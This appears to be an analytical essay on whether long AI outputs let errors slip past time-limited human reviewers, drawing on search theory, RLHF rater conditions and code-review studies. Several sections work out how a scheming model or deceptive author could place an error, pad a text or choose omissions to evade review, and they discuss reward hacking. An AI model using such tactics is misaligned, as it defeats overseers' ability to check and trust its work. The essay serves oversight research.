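# Long AI outputs as a way to hide errors from human reviewers

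## What it means to hide an error by length

People with limited time check much of what AI systems write before anyone relies on it. They can miss a mistake because it is subtle, or because it sits among so much correct material that they never look at it closely. If length does hide errors this way, a deceptive model could benefit, and so could a model whose training rewards whatever reviewers approve.

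Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes to approve or reject a program that handles refunds for a shop. The shop accepts returns up to and including day 30, but one line of the program tests for "fewer than 30 days" instead of "30 days or fewer", so the program refuses a customer who comes in on the last day. If the program has 40 lines, the reviewer can spend 15 seconds on each. If the same mistake is in an 800-line program, and the other 799 lines are correct, the reviewer can spend only three-quarters of a second on each.

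The ten-minute limit comes from a real experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. The students could run the program as well as read it, and in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Simple tests would not help the refund reviewer, because the program handles a purchase from last week and a purchase from last year correctly. The wrong line is a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no visible failure, so the reviewer probably has to find it by reading.

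### The dilution claim

The claim is that when a reviewer's total time and effort are fixed, adding more correct material around an error makes the reviewer less likely to catch it. The fixed total is the reviewer's *attention budget*, and the drop in the chance of catching the error is *dilution*.

This example depends heavily on the fixed time budget, which leaves less time for each line of the longer program. With 200 minutes for the 800 lines, the reviewer would again have 15 seconds per line. If the reviewer still missed the error more often than in the short program, the cause would have to be length itself, perhaps because the reviewer got tired or had forgotten line 60 by line 600. Complexity is a separate factor, since 40 lines of nested conditions can be harder to check than 800 lines of price list. But real programs tend to become more tangled as they get longer. A comparison of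 long and short programs from a company's files will therefore usually mix length, complexity and time per line, and a drop in errors caught could come from any of them.

Some evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers check less well when they have less time per item, even if the items don't get longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more material than they can check, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were of lower average validity. Giving reviewers longer items without more time puts them under much the same pressure.

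Extra material can also help the reviewer, however. If a comment in the long program reads "returns accepted through day 30", the reviewer has the answer. A sensible reviewer would also look for the refund rule instead of spreading ten minutes evenly over 800 lines. Either would weaken dilution, possibly eliminating it.

Dilution also applies only to errors in the text. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal drafting, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing controlling precedent. A lawyer can check the citation against the record, but has to redo the research to find the missing precedent, however short the draft, because nothing on the page points to it.

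### Persuasion, and more to get wrong

A long answer may persuade people because it looks more careful than a short one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. That takes no more than a minute to read, so dilution is an unlikely cause. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without an explanation and also found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

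Added text can also help reviewers. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), longer written explanations helped people judge a system's answers better than concise ones did, while longer spoken explanations made them worse at it. This may be because readers can skip and go back more easily than listeners can.

Longer texts also contain more errors because there is more in them to get wrong. If each line of a program has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, a 40-line program has about a 4% chance of containing at least one error and an 800-line program about 55%. Naito makes the same point about the number of documents. If an institution receives *V* outputs, each with probability *p* of containing an error, and reviewers detect an error with probability *d*, then *Vp*(1 − *d*) errors go undetected. Doubling *V* doubles the number of missed errors,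 even though no single error has become harder to see. Naito has not calibrated the theory against data, but this part is only arithmetic. So more missed errors in long documents are not evidence of dilution. To test for dilution, an experimenter has to put the same error into a long text and a short one.

### Who does the checking

Some of the reviewers are raters, paid workers who read a model's answers and score them. Their scores can be used in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models after they have learned from text. As Wen and colleagues describe it, developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the second. Developers want correct answers, but in practice they can collect only the opinions of hurried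 raters, and the training uses the second model's approximation of those opinions. An error that a rater misses therefore earns the model the same reward as a correct answer.

According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, which relays reporting by 404 Media, a contractor at OpenAI reads a user's prompt, compares four answers, notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the expected behaviour, and scores each answer from 1 to 7. Raters of Google's earlier chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those who were given an estimated time per task felt that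 it was often too short for accurate work. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one contractor said that her client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

These are workers' own accounts, and none of them relates the time allowed to the length of the answer. But if an employer sets a time limit per task and does not extend it for long answers, reviewers have a fixed attention budget. Their ratings also do not always affect a model directly. When Google's contractors were told to rate only the parts of a specialised prompt that they understood, the company responded that single ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure quality, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

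In most software teams, a colleague reads and approves each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists studies with conflicting findings on whether AI-written changes are generally larger. Reviewers do seem to be receiving more changes, as most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported a higher volume of pull requests.

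The human reviewers of AI output also include experts who check research, some of it on AI itself. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A flaw that reviewers miss at this stage may end up in a trained model, where it may go unnoticed and where removing it means retraining. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Their main claim is plausible, although they are arguing for a new kind of audit and chose quotations that support their case.

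*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues present two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) covers both by referring to work that is too difficult or too costly for experts to verify directly. Dilution is a problem of the effort that checking takes, since the refund reviewer understands the rule and would see the wrong line at once if somebody pointed to it.

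Reviewers sometimes have to check *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer, also known as a chain of thought. A trace gives the reviewer more information than an answer alone, but also more to read. Recchia and colleagues describe PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels that each mark one step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect. Labelling this way requires attention to every step, which a reviewer with ten minutes cannot give to a long trace.

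### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a reviewer judges 20 programs of 100 lines each. An experimenter has put one known mistake, called a *planted error*, into each of ten programs and left the other ten correct. The reviewer can only approve or reject each program, and rejecting a flawed one counts as catching its error. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer's situation | Flawed programs rejected, of 10 (detection rate) | Sound programs rejected, of 10 (false-alarm rate) | Correct verdicts, of 20 | Defects found per 1,000 lines (defect density) |
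|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as usual | 5 (50%) | 1 (10%) | 14 | 2.5 |
| Told to be strict | 8 (80%) | 4 (40%) | 14 | 4 |
| Given more time | 8 (80%) | 1 (10%) | 17 | 4 |

The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. A *false alarm* is a correct program, passage or answer that the reviewer marks as wrong. Strictness raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points, and the number of correct verdicts doesn't change. The reviewer rejects more programs but is no better at telling good ones from bad. Someone who rejected all 20 programs without reading them would have a detection rate of 100%.

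Usually fewer than half of programs are flawed, so false alarms make up a larger share of rejections. If ten out of 100 programs were flawed, the reviewer working as usual would catch five of them and reject nine sound programs. The strict reviewer would catch eight but reject 36 sound programs, so fewer than one in five rejections would be correct.

Comparing the detection and false-alarm rates also helps to distinguish persuasion from dilution. If a long text impresses reviewers, they should approve more of everything, which lowers both rates. A reviewer who runs out of time reads about as many lines of a long program as of a short one, and so has about as many chances to object to something correct. Dilution should therefore lower detection without a matching fall in false alarms.

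*Defect density*, in the last column, is the number of defects found per line or per thousand lines reviewed. It is the easiest of these figures to get from a company's records, but it can mislead, because a reviewer who finds every error in very clean code will still have a low density. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were, which usually means planting them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports one such study, by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

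Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on oversight measures whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less of it measures whether they identify the actual flaw. A reviewer who rejects the refund program over a harmless variable name has reached the right verdict without finding the error. Terms also vary between papers. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong output that the reviewer approves, which is a missed error, not a false alarm.

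### Accident, training and intent

Bodkin and colleagues list accidental flaws, reward hacking and scheming among the things researchers may overlook when they do not read AI output carefully. Any of these could explain the refund line.

An accidental error may come from a misunderstood requirement. Its position doesn't depend on the reviewer's habits, so it could as easily be on line 3 as on line 700.

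*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the job that the measure stands for. A model can do this without planning to. Raters lower its score only for the errors they catch, so over many rounds training can reduce the errors that people notice and leave the rest. If raters also favour long answers, training pushes the model towards longer answers too. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned from upvotes on a question-and-answer site to write lengthy, lower-quality responses. Their own experiments studied misleading behaviour that no developer intended, and found that wrong outputs became more convincing after RLHF.

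*Scheming* means that a model pursues its own aims and conceals them from the people overseeing it. A scheming model or a deceptive human author can choose where to put an error. The author might put it on line 640, in a run of near-identical rules that readers skim, and might have written the whole run to hide it. The author can also choose an error that passes the obvious tests.

A reviewer with ten minutes to find one wrong line among 800 may be less likely to find it if the author chose where to put it than if it got there by accident. Detection rates from experiments that scatter errors at random fit accidental errors best, and may overstate how often reviewers would catch deliberately placed ones. But padding is risky for an author who wants to hide an error, because a reviewer who expected 40 lines and receives 800 has reason to be suspicious before reading any of them, and can send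 the program back. Hiding an error by length should therefore be easiest where long outputs are already normal.

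## A model of a reviewer with limited time

A formula from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the Second World War to hunt German submarines, gives a first estimate of how fast the chance of catching one error falls as the text around it grows. A patrol aircraft with a few hours of fuel and a large area of sea to search faces much the same problem as the refund reviewer with ten minutes to check 800 lines.

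*Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) traces search theory to *Search and Screening*, a 1946 Navy report by the mathematician Bernard Koopman. The report was confidential, and the theory reached a wider public a decade later. *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956) applied probability to detection, and Koopman (1957) completed the series with material similar to a chapter of the report.

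### The detection formula

If a reviewer spreads a fixed amount of time evenly over a text, the chance *P* of catching one particular error is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*cT*/*L*)

*T* is the reviewer's time in hours, *L* is the length of the text in lines, and *c* is the reviewer's speed in lines effectively checked per hour. The expression exp(−*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. Search theorists call the ratio *cT*/*L* the coverage. A coverage of 2 means the reviewer has enough time to check every line twice.

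The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives the formula for a searcher crossing an area of sea, and the same steps work for a text. Suppose an hour of review consists of 322 glances, each at one line picked at random. (The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative.) In a 200-line program, each glance has a 199 in 200 chance of missing the wrong line. The chance that all 322 miss it is 199/200 multiplied by itself 322 times, or about 20%, so the reviewer catches the error about 80% of the time. In a 1,000-line program, each glance has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing the wrong line. All 322 miss it about 72% of the time, so the reviewer catches the error about 28% of the time. Dividing the hour into ever smaller glances turns this repeated multiplication into the exponential in the formula.

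In one hour, the reviewer catches the error 55% of the time if the text is 400 lines long and 15% of the time if it is 2,000 lines long. Once a text is long, doubling its length roughly halves the chance that the reviewer catches the error.

The derivation assumes that the error is equally likely to be on any line, and that the reviewer works at a constant speed and recognises the error on seeing it. It also assumes that the glances are independent, so the reviewer sees some lines several times and others never.

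The model assumes random glances, but most people read from top to bottom. A reviewer who never looked at a line twice could check 322 lines in the hour. They would catch every error in 200 lines, 80% of those in 400, 32% in 1,000 and 16% in 2,000. The U.S. Coast Guard treats random search as the lower bound on what an organised search should achieve, and a perfect sweep like this as the upper bound. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, a NASA study of people looking for a target on a display, uses a similar pair of extremes. The two bounds are close for long texts because the reviewer has too little time to read most of the lines in any order, so dilution does not depend on the reviewer being disorganised.

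Researchers have applied the same law to people inspecting images and manufactured parts. Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, describes a version in which the searched area replaces *L*. Kee also reports that Melloy and colleagues used aircraft inspection tasks to study the trade-off between speed and accuracy. For inspectors who searched at random, accuracy rose with the number of times their eyes came to rest and fell with the number of places to look. This effect is fairly similar to dilution, although spotting a crack is a different task from understanding a program.

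According to *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), the formula describes trained people looking for a small bright spot on a plain background. But when soldiers look for a target in a real landscape, their chance of finding it often levels off at a ceiling below 100%, however long they look. Clutter lowers that ceiling and slows the approach to it. For a reviewer, the ceiling is the share of errors the reviewer would recognise with the line in plain view. If that share is four in five, the detection rates at 200 and 1,000 lines fall from 80% and 28% to 64% and 22%, and more time could not raise either above 80%. Complexity can therefore reduce detection by lowering the ceiling or the speed *c*, while length reduces it by increasing *L*.

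### Several errors in one text

So far the text has contained one error, whatever its length. Suppose instead that it contains one error per 100 lines and the reviewer still has an hour.

| Lines (illustrative) | Chance of catching a given error | Errors present | Expected number found | Expected number missed | Found per 1,000 lines (defect density) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
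| 400 | 55% | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 15% | 20 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 1.5 |

The reviewer finds more errors in the longer texts, but never more than about 3.2 on average, because the 322 lines effectively checked contain only that many. The number missed rises from less than one to 17.

Defect density falls by more than four-fifths. The reviewer in the table works at the same speed and with the same care at every length, but has less time for each line of a longer change. A manager looking only at the last column might wrongly conclude that reviewers get tired or careless with long changes.

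A reviewer who rejects a text on finding any error is in a better position. With one error per 100 lines, the chance of finding at least one is 96% at every length in the table, because the extra errors in a longer text exactly offset the reviewer having less time per line. Length therefore doesn't help an author who makes mistakes at a steady rate avoid rejection, but it does help one who plants a single error among correct lines. It also helps the remaining errors get through if the reviewer asks for fixes only to the errors found and then approves the rest.

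These figures are calculated as if the search for each error were separate. *Predicting Search Performance for Multiple Targets* (1980) extended the models of random and systematic search to several faults in one field. Kee describes later experiments in which people found the second and third targets faster than the random model predicted. The table may therefore somewhat underestimate how well reviewers do on texts with many errors.

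### Reading evenly or closely

A reviewer with an hour and 1,000 lines could read only 200 randomly chosen lines, with the care they would give a 200-line program. The sample has a 20% chance of including the error, and the reviewer then has an 80% chance of catching it, so the overall chance of catching it is 16%. Reading all 1,000 lines evenly gives a 28% chance.

Spreading effort evenly across the lines works best because each further look at the same line helps less. A first look might reveal the error, while a fifth probably won't. Hohzaki sets out Koopman's general solution for dividing effort among places where a target might be. If every place is equally likely to hold the target and equally easy to search, each should get the same effort.

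The advantage of reading every line at the same speed disappears if fast reading catches nothing. An hour on 200 lines allows 18 seconds per line, and an hour on 1,000 lines allows 3.6. If following a line takes at least four seconds, reading all 1,000 lines at the same speed has no chance of finding the error, while reading a sample closely still has a 16% chance. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes the exponential law as fairly realistic for many military searches but clearly flawed for others, and extends Koopman's solution to other laws of detection. Real reviewing probably involves both errors that fast reading can catch and errors that it can't. Someone skimming a program may notice a misspelled name, but is much less likely to notice that a test for "fewer than 30 days" should include day 30.

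Knowing where to look matters more than either method. Extra lines make almost no difference if the reviewer can safely ignore them. Suppose the reviewer has good reason to think that the error has an 80% chance of being in the 100 lines that handle refunds and a 20% chance of being in the other 900. Under Koopman's solution, the reviewer spends the whole hour on the 100 lines and has about a 77% chance of catching the error.

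### Changing the assumptions

A reviewer who spends five hours on 1,000 lines has the same coverage as one who spends one hour on 200, so the detection rate returns to 80%. With two hours, it would be 47%. Finding out how much time reviewers actually add for longer changes requires code review records, but search theory can suggest how much they should add.

Kee describes models in which an inspector stops at the time that gives the highest expected payoff. Drury and Chi tested such models on ten people inspecting printed circuit boards under different fault rates and costs, and Kee reports that the results supported the models. Suppose a reviewer should spend one hour on 200 lines, after which there is a 20% chance of having missed the error and the expected benefit of another minute of checking equals the value of that minute. If the text containing the possible error is 400 lines long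 instead, each minute covers half as large a share of it. The reviewer should therefore stop when the chance of having missed the error is twice as high, at 40%, which happens after about 68 minutes. At 1,000 lines, the best stopping time is zero, so the text isn't worth reading at all.

This result depends on the possible harm staying the same as the text grows. If the reviewer expects errors in proportion to length, a minute spent on a long text is as useful as a minute spent on a short one, and the reviewer should spend the full five hours on 1,000 lines. So a sensible reviewer is most vulnerable to hidden errors when a text is long and appears almost entirely correct.

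**Reviewers who expect few errors.** The same calculation applies to trust. If the reviewer of 200 lines comes to think an error is half as likely, the best review time falls from an hour to 34 minutes, and the chance of catching an error, if there is one, falls from 80% to 60%. If the reviewer thinks an error is one-fifth as likely, he or she should approve the program unread. Iida (1984) gives a similar condition for search in general, which is that searching until the target is found makes sense only if the reward for finding it is large enough. An author with a long record of correct work can therefore gain from a single planted error, even a short one. Experiments on rare errors also measure whether people miss more of them for reasons other than sensibly saving time.

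Fatigue reduces the width of sea an observer can effectively search, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. If fatigue halved a reviewer's speed after the first hour, five hours on 1,000 lines would give a 62% chance of catching the error instead of 80%. This loss comes from the length of the output, since the time per line is unchanged.

Some errors show up only when two passages are compared. One part of the refund program might count the day of purchase as day 0, and another part, 600 lines later, might count it as day 1. Either line would be fine alone. If the reviewer has to notice both lines, and the chances of noticing each are independent, the detection rate is the square of the single-line rate. It falls from 64% at 200 lines to about 8% at 1,000 and 2% at 2,000. In long texts, doubling the length cuts the detection rate to about a quarter. These rates are too high, because they assume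 that the reviewer remembers the first line on reaching the second.

A deceptive author who knows the reviewer will spend the whole hour on the refund code can put the error in one of the other 900 lines. The reviewer still believes there is a 77% chance of catching any error, but the chance of catching this one is zero. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) studies this gap in search and rescue, where a plan based on wrong beliefs about a location can be less likely to succeed than the searchers think.

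Hohzaki surveys games in which one player hides something and the other looks for it. In a simple version, the hider picks one of several places, the searcher looks in one, and a find is worth more in some places than in others. At the equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing plan, both choose each place with a probability inversely proportional to the value of a find there. If all places are alike, both players choose each with equal probability. The detection formula rests on the same assumption about location, so an author gains from choosing where to put an error only if the reviewer is predictable or some passages are harder to check than others.

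Suppose a program has ten passages, and the reviewer has time to check one. The reviewer would recognise the error 80% of the time in any of the nine plain passages, but only 20% of the time in the one dense passage. Under the rule, the author should hide the error in the dense passage 31% of the time and in each of the others about 8% of the time. The reviewer should check the passages with the same frequencies, and catches the error about 6% of the time. If the error were accidental and equally likely to be anywhere, the reviewer could check any plain passage and catch it 8% of the time. Adding ten more plain passages lowers the chance of catching the strategic author's error to 3.5%. In this example, the added length helps the author more than the choice of location does.

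The same thing happens when an author sends many separate pieces of work instead of one long piece. Hohzaki describes Dresher's 1962 model of inspections under arms treaties. The inspected country can cheat at most once over a number of occasions, and the inspector can visit on only some of them. The country gains 1 if it cheats on an occasion with no visit and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. With one visit over two occasions, the country's expected gain is one-third. With one visit over ten, it is nine-elevenths, which is most of what it could get with no inspector.

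### How a longer answer can help the reviewer

The formula treats every added line as unrelated to the error. Added lines are often related to it, and this is the main argument for longer answers.

A false claim has consequences, and an author who writes more has to state some of them or work around them. Suppose a 1,000-line refund program has five places that would each expose the mistake, such as a comment, a test and a customer message that all mention day 30. The reviewer needs to reach only one of them, and the chance of doing so in an hour is 80%, the same as the chance of finding a single wrong line in 200. A longer text is no harder to check than a short one if the number of revealing places grows in proportion to its length, and easier if the number grows faster. Similarly, a detailed false story gives someone questioning a witness more to compare with the facts than "I was at home"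 does.

Longer answers can also break a hard judgement into easy ones. Suppose an expert needs an hour to verify a one-line proof that omits most of the reasoning. With the reasoning written out in 30 lines, each line might take one minute, so the whole check takes half an hour. The text is 30 times as long, but the expert's speed in lines per hour rises 60-fold, so coverage doubles. In general, expanding an answer makes its errors easier to find if it raises the reviewer's speed by a larger factor than it raises the length.

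A short answer can hide an error by omission. If a model reports only that "the program accepts returns for 30 days", the reviewer can't find the fault from that sentence, because it fits both the correct program and the faulty one. If the model has to say what happens on day 29, day 30 and day 31, the answer is longer, but the model must either reveal the fault or make a false statement that the reviewer can check. A short answer also forces the reviewer to trust the author on whatever the answer omits, and a deceptive author will choose the omissions carefully.

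These arguments strongly support asking an author to show the reasoning behind a particular claim. They support length in general much less, because a deceptive author can add material unrelated to the false claim. In the refund program, the author could add 760 correct lines about shipping rates and never mention day 30 again. Breaking an argument into steps also helps only if someone can tell which step is false. Research on AI debate has found "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments with a false conclusion whose flaw neither the judge nor an opposing debater can locate.

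### Authors who choose how much to write

In search theory, the size of the area to be searched is fixed. But economists who study limited attention have built models in which the author decides how much to write and the reader decides how much of it to read.

In a model of this kind, a firm sells a product with one feature that might put buyers off, and the law requires the firm to disclose it. The firm may also send notices about any number of irrelevant features. The buyer needs some effort to find out whether a notice matters, and can think properly about only two features before deciding. As the cost of sending notices falls towards zero, the firm sends more and more irrelevant ones. The buyer becomes less likely to pick out the one that matters, and eventually it is not worth trying. The firm has disclosed the feature truthfully and legally, but the buyer makes the same decision as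 if it had disclosed nothing.

This result depends on what buyers would do if they learned nothing more. If they would buy, the firm floods them with information, because paying attention could only change their minds against buying. If they would refuse, the firm wants to be understood, so it keeps its message short and clear. For AI output, this suggests that reviewers reward padding when they approve anything without a visible fault. When they reject anything that doesn't convince them, even a self-interested author has a reason to be brief, although it may then put its effort into sounding convincing.

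Requiring clear language does not fully solve the problem, because the firm can respond by making the product itself more complicated. For example, it can split one price into many fees and discounts with the same total. Each fee is easy to understand, but a buyer who knows two of them still knows very little about the total. A programmer could do the same by spreading the refund rule over 20 small, clearly written functions. A limit on the length of the explanation would not prevent this, and a limit on the length of the program might not either.

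Overload can also arise when nobody is trying to hide anything. When many sellers compete for one buyer's attention and contacting the buyer becomes very easy, sellers with poor offers join in. The buyer at first benefits from more choice, but then has to sort through more bad offers to find a good one, and finally gives up sorting and picks at random. Each seller ignores the trouble its message causes for the others. A team whose members all use AI to propose changes to the same code could end up in this position even if everyone is honest.

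The economic models fit language models well in that generating correct but irrelevant text with a language model takes almost no effort. They fit code review less well, because a code reviewer can usually return the text and ask for a shorter version, while the buyer in the economic model cannot do this with the notices.

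## What code review records and company reports show

The common advice that programmers should review no more than 400 lines of code at once comes largely from a 2006 study by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. People also cite the study as evidence that reviewers miss more errors in long changes, though its data also fit several other claims.

### The SmartBear study at Cisco

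Over ten months, 50 developers at the network equipment maker Cisco reviewed every change to the company's MeetingPlace conferencing software before merging it into the shared code. They used SmartBear's tool, Code Collaborator, which recorded the number of lines, the time spent and the defects that reviewers logged. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's own summary of the study, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The average is 1,280 lines per review, although a few very large changes could account for much of it.

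SmartBear did not fully trust the defect logs, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blogger's commentary on the full report, explains that a defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. A clearer variable name and a corrected refund rule therefore both counted as defects. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines. They found none in 61% of the reviews and between 10 and 130 per 1,000 lines in the others.

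Reviewers often found several times the average number of defects per line in changes of under 200 lines, but the rate fell steeply in larger ones. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit for one review and 400 the maximum. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines per hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear advised them to read no more than about 500 lines per hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

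The time limit partly follows from the other two. According to AgileConnection's article, reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines per hour takes an hour, and people's concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes. The blogger says reviewers in the full study also became much less effective after about an hour. If so, long changes would be harder to check even for a reviewer with plenty of time per line.

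SmartBear had an obvious interest in the results. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the study looked at lightweight review done with the company's own tool. This interest matters most for SmartBear's claim that reviewers using the tool found defects seven times as fast as in traditional inspections, because no group at Cisco did traditional inspections for comparison. SmartBear's marketing also makes the effect of size sound stronger. In *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, the company promises to show that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines.

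### Why density might fall

SmartBear used the density of defects found to measure how effective reviewers were. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the lower density in large changes could mean that those changes had fewer defects per line.

Developers also chose the size of their own changes, and large changes may differ from small ones in other ways. Some consist mostly of moved files or code that a program generated, which may contain few new mistakes. SmartBear expects at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. If large changes contained more mature code, that alone could halve defect density.

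Small changes can also produce very high defect densities just because they have few lines. One defect in a 50-line change is a density of 20 per 1,000 lines, the lowest possible above zero for a change that size, while one defect in a 1,000-line change is a density of 1. The highest points on a chart of individual reviews will therefore tend to be small changes, even if reviewers are equally careful with every change.

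The study also reports that reviewers found defects at a steady rate of about 15 per hour. In 94% of reviews the rate was under 20 per hour, whatever the size of the change. If the rate is steady, the density of defects found in longer changes depends on how much extra time reviewers spend on them, as this example shows.

| Lines in the change (illustrative) | Defects found in one hour | Density after one hour | Hours needed at 400 lines per hour | Defects found in that time | Density at that speed |
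|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 75 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 15 | 37.5 | 1 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

If reviewers spend an hour on every change, density falls by four-fifths as changes grow from 200 to 1,000 lines, but it stays the same if they add time in proportion to length.

The Cisco study found no clear relation between the size of a change and how fast people read it, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. If reviewers read long and short changes at the same speed and find the same number of defects per hour, they should also find the same number of defects per line. The steady rate of defects found per hour is probably the weakest of the three findings, since "under 20 per hour" is only an upper limit and most reviews found no defects.

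*Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) interprets the same study differently, saying that defects found per hour start to fall above 300 lines and drop clearly above 500. A shortage of time per line would not explain that, because in the search model a reviewer with a fixed hour finds slightly more errors as the text grows, if errors are equally common per line. A real fall in the hourly rate would point to tiredness, confusion or cleaner code in the large changes.

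In about 15% of the reviews, the programmer had added explanatory notes before the reviewer saw the code. The defect density in these reviews was never above 30 and was most often zero. The programmers may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the programmer described. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and preferred the first explanation, because reviewers argued with the notes and asked about other parts of the code. The blogger found the second more believable and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines with notes, which the study does not report. Which explanation is right also matters for AI-written code, because language models can attach a fluent explanation to every change.

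### Review speed and the 400-line rule

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides stronger evidence on speed. It analyses two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers record their time and the defects they find at each stage. A programmer who misses a defect in review may find it later in testing, so the records can be used to estimate the share of defects that review catches. The analysis controlled for several other factors, including the programmer's ability.

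Faster review was associated with a lower share of defects removed, even with these controls. Programmers who read at most 200 lines per hour caught more than half of the defects in their code. This supports the idea that time per line matters, though the programmers chose their own speed and may have slowed down for reasons the controls didn't cover. They were also checking their own programs, which they already understood. The estimate leaves out silent defects that nobody found, such as the refund program's error on day 30 if no test covered that day.

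A claim in the online textbook chapter *Modern Code Review* is poor evidence for the 400-line rule. The chapter says a much larger study found that reviewers detect 66% to 75% of all defects in changes of 200 to 400 lines. It cites *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025), which covers 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects. According to the abstract, language models scored the quality of the pull requests on six software engineering competencies. The abstract mentions no count of defects and no comparison by size.

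Even if correct, a figure of this kind would not measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. If developers submitted most of their code in changes of 200 to 400 lines, most of the defects reviewers found would be in changes of that size, however many they missed.

In an experiment by Mariotto and colleagues, 38 software professionals compared human-written descriptions of code changes with a model's improved versions. They did not significantly prefer the model's versions and often complained that these were wordy. Reviewers may dislike padding, at least when they compare versions side by side.

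*Modern Code Review* also describes research by Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), who found that reviewers read from the first file to the last mostly in changes of under 175 lines. In larger changes, some reviewers approve the easy parts first, while others find the core of the change and follow the code outwards. Starting with the core could protect against errors there, but an error in a part that looks easy would get less attention than if reviewers read every part equally closely.

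### Counting comments is not counting bugs

The Microsoft paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect. *Modern Code Review* gives a range of 14% to 25% across several studies, and adds that about three-quarters of the problems fixed in review concern how easy the code is to read and maintain.

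Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly replies that the share of comments about bugs is not a detection rate. If a reviewer finds all three bugs in a program and also makes 17 remarks about style, 15% of the comments are about bugs, but the detection rate is 100%.

The reply slightly overstates how many reviews would include a comment about a defect, suggesting that more than half would if reviews averaged four comments each. With exactly four comments per review and a 15% chance that each is about a defect, the figure would be 48%, and it would be lower if those comments were concentrated in a few reviews.

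The Microsoft figure also suggests another explanation for the results at Cisco. Since SmartBear counted every change a review caused, many of its "defects" may have been matters of style. A reviewer with 1,000 lines to read might stop mentioning names and layout to concentrate on bugs. Defect density would then fall sharply even if the reviewer missed no more bugs than before.

### Larger changes and AI

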